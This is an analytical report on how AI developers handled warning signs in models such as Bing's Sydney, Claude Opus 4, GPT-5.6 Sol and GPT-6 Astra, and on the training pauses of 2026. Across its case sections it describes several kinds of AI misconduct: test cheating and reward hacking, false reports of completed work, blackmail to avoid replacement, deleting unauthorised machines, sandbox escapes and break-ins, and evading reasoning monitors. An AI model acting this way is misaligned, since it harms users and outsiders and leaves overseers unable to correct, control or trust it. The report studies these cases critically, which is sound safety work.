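Microsoft released a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced its own chatbot. Bing Chat ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Users soon posted conversations in which it insulted them or insisted that the year was still 2022. It told a student who had published its confidential instructions that it would probably put its own survival before his. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

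Microsoft explained on 15 February that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or draw it into a tone the company had not intended. Two days later it limited users to five questions per chat and 50 a day. It raised the limits to six and 60 within the week, and further over the following months. The limits kept users out of the long conversations where the model behaved worst, but did not change how it behaved in them.

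Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But Microsoft had already tried a similar chatbot outside the lab. In November 2022 a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sidney had become rude and, when the user threatened to report it, had claimed that nobody would listen. Microsoft told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

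In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run small trials with an early version of the model before the board had reviewed them.

The complaints show that Microsoft could have found the problem before the February launch by reading its trial users' posts. They don't prove that the people who approved the launch knew about the problem. A forum post can easily go unread, and the trials may have involved a different model from the one Microsoft launched.

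### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and described a fault in the system card. When the model worked as a programming agent, it sometimes wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected without solving the problem, or it changed the tests. This usually happened after it had failed several times to find a proper solution.

Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It had noticed some of the cheating during training and introduced partial fixes before launch. To limit the cheating that remained, it advised customers to watch for long cycles of editing and testing, and to tell the model explicitly that they wanted a general solution rather than one written to fit the tests. Anthropic seems to have regarded it as a defect that programmers could manage, much like other bugs.

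Many programmers complained. Three months later, on 22 May, Anthropic announced that its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts on tasks that invite them. Commercial pressure favoured a fix in this case, because customers were paying for working code and the cheating gave them code that only appeared to work. Many GPT-4o customers, however, liked that model's faulty behaviour and objected when OpenAI removed it.

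Anthropic's decision to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks riskier in hindsight, because the company's November 2025 experiments linked this kind of cheating to deception and sabotage. Those experiments don't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same problem, and when Anthropic released the model, nobody had yet closely studied what such cheating might imply.

### Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early version and advised the company not to deploy that version, even internally. In tests that gave the model a strong goal, it tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions.

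Anthropic's own tests found that early versions of Claude Opus 4 were far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. It trained the model further and reported in the system card that the problem was largely gone from the version released on 22 May 2025. Apollo's published findings concern an early version, so the evidence that the released version improved comes from Anthropic.

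Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with another unrepaired fault. In a fictional test, the model learned that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. The company concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk, because the model had no consistent hostile aims, generally preferred to behave safely, and was not capable enough to pursue a bad aim effectively on its own.

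Anthropic's later research attributed the blackmail mainly to another gap in its safety training. Anthropic could repair the first gap before the launch because it knew which data was missing. Finding the second took months of experiments, while the model was on sale. No real case of such blackmail is known to have followed, so the judgement that the fault was tolerable has held up so far. But the argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm becomes less convincing as models become more capable.

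### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) reports that the company's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what users had asked for. OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding tasks with both models, and a monitoring model graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Sol engaged in grade 3 conduct more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used Sol for real work.

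In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the deletion on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be gone. In another case, it updated a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. Sol was better than GPT-5.5 in some respects. For example, it misrepresented whether it had finished its work about 30% less often in simulated ChatGPT conversations.

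METR met the same tendency when it tried to measure how capable the model was. Its usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. Sol extracted hidden source code that contained an expected answer, for example, and smuggled code into its submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

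| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The standard method put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR still concluded that Sol's AI research abilities were not dangerous enough to reach the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, based on the general trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Cheating on capability tests makes it harder to tell which of the framework's requirements apply, even if the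 cheating does no harm by itself.

OpenAI said it accepted the problem mainly because serious misbehaviour was still rare in absolute terms and the model had considerably sped up its staff's own work. It advised customers to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks, and said that reducing the behaviour was a major focus of its research for future models. OpenAI suspected that the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence when the model worked hardest. That makes the behaviour awkward to fix, because persistence is also much of what makes a programming agent valuable.

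METR found the visible misbehaviour reassuring in one way. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, monitored its internal use closely, and shared the incidents it found. METR argued that if those practices caught cheating, they would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thought this especially plausible because, in one incident OpenAI reported, Sol had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

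Models other than OpenAI's cheated too. On 21 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. As long as every developer's models cheat, a company loses little business by selling one that does.

After the release, AISI discovered that models in one of its own exercises had taken unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. AISI had run seven models 122 times on simulated networks, with internet access left on so that the models could download tools. OpenAI attributes two of the 19 events to Sol and the rest to another company's models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking by Sol, so the episode does not show what customers would see.

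### GPT-6 Astra and the monitors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight weeks after the date on Sol's system card. The model went first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

The main warning sign was unusual because it concerned OpenAI's ability to see misbehaviour. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company reported a substantial fall in monitorability, because Astra's written reasoning was less likely to reveal what the model was doing wrong. Its tests found that:

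- When OpenAI told the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, and occasionally escaped monitors that could see only the reasoning.
- When OpenAI instructed it to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.
- It could do much more without writing any reasoning at all. AISI's results suggest that the length of task it could manage this way had grown about tenfold, although OpenAI does not plan to offer a mode without reasoning.
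- It showed no evidence of hiding its real reasoning in coded form inside ordinary text.

Most of this appeared when OpenAI asked the model to evade monitoring, so it shows an ability more than an inclination. But the ability had been growing. OpenAI measures how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, because a model that can do this might also be able to disguise its thinking. For reasoning of about 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.4% of the time and Sol 1.3%. In July, OpenAI wrote that it was investigating why Sol's rate was higher. In September, Astra was significantly better at this than Sol, and OpenAI was still investigating. It was fairly confident that it had not caused the change by grading the reasoning directly, and quite confident that the model's design was not responsible.

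OpenAI therefore released Astra with a stronger form of a warning sign whose cause it had been looking for since at least July, and added safeguards around the model. It began monitoring all external use in which Astra works with tools, which takes significant computing power. It also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first. Before the launch, OpenAI had paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

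An obvious weakness of the monitoring is its dependence on the property that declined. OpenAI's production monitor reads the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be noticeable. But monitoring both also became significantly less effective than it had been for Sol, according to the system card passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, remains hard to detect because it looks much like an honest mistake.

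### Was Astra better aligned?

OpenAI released Astra anyway on the grounds that the model behaved better. It wrote that the alignment tests "make us confident in still deploying this model". Most of these tests favour Astra by a wide margin.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
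| Looked for a way round an access warning | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by a safety reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions left on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

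A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. AISI built a test for this behaviour after models had carried out such attacks on real projects. It gave GPT-6 Astra a hard hacking exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in the same test.

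AISI published these rates on 28 September, but OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when it launched the model. The model's system card reports an earlier AISI test in which Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, this fell to 2 of 500. The September rates may come from a later version of the test, so the difference between 12% and 29.2% does not establish a trend.

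Astra often detected that it was near a boundary. According to the system card, it asked for permission in 81% of the cases AISI examined, but in 27% it went ahead after only an automated reply, sometimes after identifying the reply as automated in its reasoning. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking first is an improvement, but the benefit is lost when the model treats an automated reply as consent.

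One possible reason AISI's comparison points the other way from OpenAI's is that the models differ in skill. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, so a model can score low because it isn't good enough to complete them. Sol attacked OpenAI's planted systems in more than half of the hardest cases, so its 6.3% in AISI's test may reflect limited ability as much as restraint. But AISI also reports that Astra carried out more unauthorised activity in general, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

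Another possibility is that Astra treated the two situations differently. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training, although it did not train on environments like its planted-system test. Attacking a stranger's software project over the internet may be further from what that training covered. Astra may also have realised that AISI's environment was fake, as its reasoning often suggested. If it attacks only targets it correctly identifies as simulated, the result is less worrying. But models from another developer had earlier described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted against them, so a model's belief that its target is simulated is not a dependable safeguard.

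Astra's awareness of being tested also weakens the results that favour it. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests, the rate reached 50.6% at Astra's highest effort. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

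In the most realistic of its tests, OpenAI ran both models on 54,218 replayed coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. However, the monitor judged the models partly by their reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less revealing. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour only 47% as often as Sol's, the true rates would be equal. That would be a very large drop for grade 3 misbehaviour, which is mostly visible in the models' actions. Astra also had about 57% fewer serious cases in the tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. So Astra probably behaved better than Sol in ordinary coding work, but how much better is uncertain.

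Sol is also a weak baseline. OpenAI had reported in July that Sol misbehaved more often than GPT-5.5, so halving Sol's rate might only bring it back to about GPT-5.5's level.

METR had warned in June that fewer visible faults could mean better concealment. The tests can't rule that out for Astra, though the simplest reading is that OpenAI's training reduced several specific behaviours while it became harder to check for others. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the alignment part of the system card to stress that seeing no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. It added that if monitorability kept falling in future models, it would probably soon lose much of its confidence that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

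OpenAI decided not to ship GPT-6.1 Astra but continued the series. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It solved AISI's most advanced hacking test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, although AISI had expected the test to last for months. OpenAI proposed its industry-wide monitorability threshold only after releasing the model.

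### The case for releasing and disclosing

Developers can reasonably defend these releases by arguing that every model has faults, and that a company that waited for a faultless one would never release anything. On this view, the risk to the public depends on the whole product, including filters, monitoring and limits on access, so a fault in the model can be acceptable if the safeguards around it are good. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. However, a developer's own staff and outside testers often work without those safeguards, and the known break-ins happened under those conditions.

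Withholding a model can also leave people using a worse one. If OpenAI had withheld Astra in September, customers would have kept using Sol, which did worse on nearly all of OpenAI's tests. This is a good reason to replace Sol, but a weaker reason to make its replacement much more capable. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical and Sol's below Critical. A model that misbehaves half as often isn't necessarily safer if it can do far more damage each time.

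Real use also uncovers problems that tests miss, as Scott argued about Bing. If outsiders treat every disclosure as a scandal, companies will disclose less. The 2026 system cards are far more informative than anything Microsoft published about Sydney, and most of the criticism above relies on figures that OpenAI chose to publish.

OpenAI used the phrase "low absolute rates" for Sol, whose rate of 0.135% is about one serious flag in 740 tasks. Astra's rate is one in 1,600. Over a million similar tasks, that would be about 1,350 flags for Sol and 630 for Astra, though OpenAI cautions that these tasks come from its own staff and may not represent customers' use. In most such incidents, somebody would lose an afternoon or some files. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the worst few are, which is hard to judge from rates.

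### Who weighs the risk

The main objection to this practice is that the company that decides whether the risk is acceptable also collects the revenue. Suppose, with invented figures, that a launch is worth 100 to the company and 100 to its customers, and that a serious incident would cost the company 1,000 and everyone else 9,000. The company gains from launching if the probability of an incident is below 10%, but the launch is worthwhile for society as a whole only if the probability is below 2%. If the probability is between 2% and 10%, even an entirely honest company would launch when the expected harm to society exceeds the benefit. This would happen without any rivals, but a rival about to launch would widen that range by making it more valuable to go first.

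Developers that assess their own models also influence what the public hears about them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's launch, lists the seven most important things to know about the model's safety. One is the fall in monitorability, which a company trying to hide bad news would have left out. Another is that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. None of the seven mentions that the model had attacked software projects in AISI's simulations. That finding is in the full system card, where far fewer people would have seen it.

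Outside testers provide a partial check. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example, since Anthropic retrained the model before releasing it. But Anthropic decided whether the retraining was enough, and the problem was fairly easy to fix once it had found the missing data. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The evaluation focused on Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment. AISI, a government body, published its results on Astra separately, but by then the model had been on sale for more than three weeks.

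When Anthropic and OpenAI judged a fault tolerable in these cases, no outsider had the power to stop the launch. That alone doesn't show that they judged badly. The cases also can't show how often developers hold models back, because all of them involve released models.

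## Training paused after warning signs

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly paused training, testing or using their own models. Each pause covered only some of the company's work, so its scope matters as much as its length.

| Developer and date | What led to it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | A model got round its restrictions | Employees' use of that model | While OpenAI built new safeguards |
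| OpenAI, July | The break-in at Hugging Face | Research jobs in which models ran code or could reach the internet | Varied, as OpenAI cleared each job separately |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Signs that Astra might be Critical in hacking | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Varied, with many jobs still stopped on 18 August |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The break-in and Astra's abilities | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
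| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The same | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, July and August | Probably its own models' break-ins | External hacking tests and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

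### A model that got round its restrictions

The model in the first row was a long-horizon model, which can work on a task for a long time without help. OpenAI's employees were already using it when the company found that it would get around instructions and restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI stopped using it internally, built new safeguards and publicly described the episode.

The blogger thezvi thought OpenAI did "a good thing" by pausing and by publishing the details. He also approved of the new safeguards as an attempt at AI control, which assumes a model may be misaligned and tries to limit the damage it can do. But he objected that control doesn't fix the misalignment. If a model gets around restrictions whenever that helps it finish a task, better safeguards and a better memory for instructions will make incidents rarer without changing that tendency. He thinks people are now so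 used to misaligned models that they respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned use.

The same objection can be made to the later pauses. A developer can use a pause to repair the model or the environment it works in. The developer can often repair the environment in days or weeks, but finding out why a model behaves as it does may take months.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

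In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, the models used a previously unknown security flaw to escape the test environment and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

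METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them and were less focused on stealing the answers, so the break-in looks like an extreme case of reward hacking.

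OpenAI responded by stopping research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", according to its post of 18 August, and then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

Over the following weeks OpenAI isolated its research jobs more strictly from the internet and from each other. It removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, and began using its own models to simulate attacks on the research environment. In its account of the incident, OpenAI also promised much more computing power for monitoring and tighter control over access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It warned that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable.

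OpenAI explained how the agents got out and why it failed to notice in time. It is less clear why the agents tried to get out. METR's finding describes their goal during the test, but not what in their training led them to break into another company to achieve it.

### The August slowdown

The next pause began before the model involved was known to have harmed anyone. In early August, OpenAI's tests of Astra, which it was preparing for release, showed large advances in hacking. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause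 in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also stated that Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is the clearest case of a written rule producing a pause in 2026. The model's capabilities triggered the pause, and OpenAI acted within a day of reaching its conclusion about them, although it was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face. Each job resumed once it met the new standard. On 18 August many jobs were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

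The 18 August post also disclosed that OpenAI had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Altman said that capabilities had been improving much faster and that the company had committed to intervene when they outpaced its ability to keep the models safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

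Most of this work concerned the environment, but some concerned the models. For its most capable models, OpenAI began applying its alignment methods at more stages of RL. It was improving the reward models, which score behaviour during training, so that they would detect and discourage unsafe actions more reliably. It was also training models to be more honest about what they had done and to exploit weaknesses in their rewards less often. These measures try to train away misbehaviour before a model is finished. They may work, but earlier experiments suggest that OpenAI would need tests that differ from the training to find out.

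OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so outsiders probably learned of it only after it ended. It listed the work it had done but did not list any test that its research environments had to pass before training could restart. The pause could have lasted as long as the work required, or its length could have been fixed in advance.

OpenAI set a more demanding condition for its largest planned RL run. The company first ran smaller training jobs and tests to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, ten days after announcing the hold. Of all OpenAI's conditions in 2026, this one came closest to testing whether the model itself was safe to train further. But OpenAI did not specify what result would have kept the run on hold, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the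 condition was to meet.

### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic also faced break-ins by Claude. It disclosed three from hacking tests on 30 July and found a fourth in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external hacking tests and had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. RL environments are simulated settings, with tasks and tools, in which a model practises.

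These pauses were narrower than OpenAI's September halt. Anthropic stopped the kinds of work that seemed most dangerous and continued other training. That response is sensible if the danger comes from particular environments, but less adequate if a model has already learned to ignore limits and also does so in other work.

KTVU lists similar incidents at two other developers. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company while Irregular, a security startup, was testing it. Google reported on 18 September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a hacking test. Neither company seems to have announced a pause in training because of these incidents. They may have paused privately, but the comparison suggests that a break-in alone does not force a developer to stop training.

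### The September halt

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to work out who wrote a blog post, using clues and fragments of text. It got past the company's internet restrictions through a badly configured part of the network and asked a public chatbot questions.

According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI's monitor detected this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer started work three minutes after that. But no one stopped the run for about two and a half hours. If staff had kept to the 30-minute limit that OpenAI set in August for unexplained serious alerts, the run would have stopped in about 50 minutes. They may not have thought the limit applied, since OpenAI found that its monitor had rated some similar cases as less severe than they were.

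OpenAI's review also found that other agents had reached outside services by the same kind of route. In some of those cases, the company had concluded that the agent never got out because it failed to get the information it was seeking, although its requests had reached services beyond the isolated environment. The company could have misjudged this warning sign without any competition. A team in a hurry would be more likely to make this error, but nothing in the account shows that this team was hurried.

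OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026), and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

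The reports differ on when the halt began. The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing OpenAI's safety post of 18 November, reports that it lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, so an 11-day halt would have begun on 20 September, the day of the escape. But Condon dates the decision to 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Both dates could be right if OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September and the others five days later. In that case most of its leading models would have been idle for about six days.

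OpenAI used the pause mainly to close the gap. It installed two independent blocks, either of which should be enough to prevent such an escape, and limited which outside addresses its research systems could look up. When training resumed, the models had no live internet connection.

The company also built Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Before a model produces any output, the software that runs it must get permission from Control Room, which starts refusing requests within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail. Most of the delay in September came after a person had begun to look at the alert, so a faster way to stop jobs would not have helped much on its own. A more useful feature is that the monitor, an AI model, can order a stop without waiting for a person, but its false alarms will stop legitimate work.

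OpenAI also decided not to resume training the affected model, and planned to start a new run with more alignment measures and tests. This costs much more than a patch, and it suggests that the company did not trust further training to remove whatever the model had learned. But if the old run had taught the model to look for ways round its restrictions, the new run could teach the new model the same thing unless OpenAI identified and changed the part of training responsible.

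Training also resumed before OpenAI had finished investigating. The company had notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents had bypassed security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways, and it expected reviewing such cases to take several months. Some agents had used exposed passwords or got past paywalls. On 18 June, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal and opened some private files. According to the Australian authorities, it did not access anyone's personal data.

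OpenAI discovered the Australian incident on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Its 18 August post did not mention the Australian incident and gave two reasons for the slowdown, the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability. By then, the company had found at least one more case of an agent entering an outsider's system.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

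On 30 November, two months after OpenAI resumed training, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that this moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic described the delay as a precaution and said it made the decision independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom.

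Amodei wanted the time for security and alignment. His main worries were that AI models are becoming good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that they are increasingly helping to develop their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to oversee. Security can take a company a lot of work. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, although many may have been minor.

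The delay lasts at least six weeks from 30 November, so training could restart on 11 January at the earliest. Amodei has said he could extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on security and safety. Because no specific warning sign prompted the delay, observers cannot judge the restart by whether Anthropic found the cause. They could check whether alignment or security had measurably improved by January, but only if Anthropic published a measure.

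METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Mint. On that estimate, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. But the delay may postpone less than that, because it does not by itself stop a company from doing more RL on its existing models, and much of the recent improvement in agents has come from RL. Anthropic needed months to trace why its models blackmailed people in tests, so six weeks is unlikely to be enough to explain a new fault of that kind.

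Amodei does not regard the delay as a step towards stopping. In his essay, he calls pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". The delay shows a willingness to wait when nothing in particular has gone wrong. Anthropic's response to a serious warning sign in the middle of pretraining is untested, and stopping then would leave a half-trained model and idle computers.

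### How much restraint the pauses show

The best argument that these pauses show restraint is that nobody outside the companies ordered them. When OpenAI halted training in September, President Trump was telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Google and Meta seem to have carried on after break-ins of their own. OpenAI gave up a training run and stopped most of its work on its best models. In an essay of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September halt had hurt its competitive position. Anthropic waited even though no incident had forced it to. The companies also published details that embarrassed them, including that it took two and a half hours to stop an escaped agent.

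Critics can reply that most of the pauses came late. Five of the eight in the table followed incidents in which AI agents had entered or used other people's systems without permission. The September incident was much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, but by then OpenAI had learned of a series of other incidents. Only the 7 August pause in work on Astra and Anthropic's November delay clearly came before the models concerned had done any known harm. Condon notes that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing the companies to slow down, so the companies may have paused partly to avoid stricter measures.

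The Altman and Brockman essay makes OpenAI's restraint look more voluntary than it was. It says the September halt was for safety and security work, but does not mention that an agent had just escaped. A reader who knew only the essay could easily mistake the halt for a precaution like Anthropic's.

The pauses were also short, though whether they were too short depends on what needed fixing. Engineers can close a hole in a network within 11 days, but whatever makes a model look for holes is a different problem, and it matters more after training. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. Once employees start using a model, it has access to far more, and OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment, according to IT之家. A model that escaped less often in training only because there were fewer ways out could cause trouble then.

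The events between July and September are the best available test of whether the pauses worked. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new network controls so that a single compromised job could not reach the internet. Five weeks later, an agent reached it through a faulty setting. The earlier work had therefore not made the research environment secure or stopped agents from trying to get out. But detection had improved a great deal. OpenAI needed days to learn in July that its agents had broken into another company, while its monitor detected an escape in September within 15 minutes. The July agents were also far more destructive. One later incident does not show that models had become better behaved, but the new safeguards probably limited the harm.

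The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to restart. According to OpenAI's November post, its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to move a model to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. All of these people work for OpenAI or govern it. Outsiders examined some of the evidence, and METR published its findings on Hugging Face two days before OpenAI restarted its largest run. But METR had been asked what happened in July and had no say over the restart.

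A developer can judge for itself when to resume training without restarting too early. It knows the most about its own systems, and an outside body might have taken months to reach the same answer. But outsiders cannot check whether a condition such as being confident in additional safeguards has been met. If one company resumes because its tests came back clean and another because a rival is about to launch, both can truthfully announce that they are now confident. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know before the restart which tests the company planned to run and which results would have prolonged the pause.

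OpenAI has since begun requiring an approved safety case before it runs any research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider. If OpenAI published these cases or let embedded evaluators read them, outsiders could check the next restart after a pause against an argument written beforehand. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, so its pretraining delay could be the first of these pauses whose end outsiders can observe.

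## Releases delayed, restricted or cancelled

A developer that pauses training saves some of the cost of the work it stops. When it holds back a finished model, it has already paid for the training and earns nothing from the model while its rivals keep selling theirs. Developers have done this for two reasons. Sometimes the model misbehaves, for example by deceiving its users. More often the model does as it is told, but the developer worries that criminals or hostile states might misuse it to cause harm. Holding back a release over misuse shows that a company will give up revenue for safety, but only holding one back over misalignment shows how the company responds to a warning sign of misalignment. The clearest recent example of a release held back over misalignment is GPT-6.1 Astra.

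### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a few hours after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The company had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its programming agent, Codex.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations. One tested honesty about its own actions, and in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. The other tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope. The model would carry on with a task without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Each fault makes the other worse. If an agent deletes the wrong files and admits it, the user can try to restore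 them, but a user who reads a false report may not know that anything is missing.

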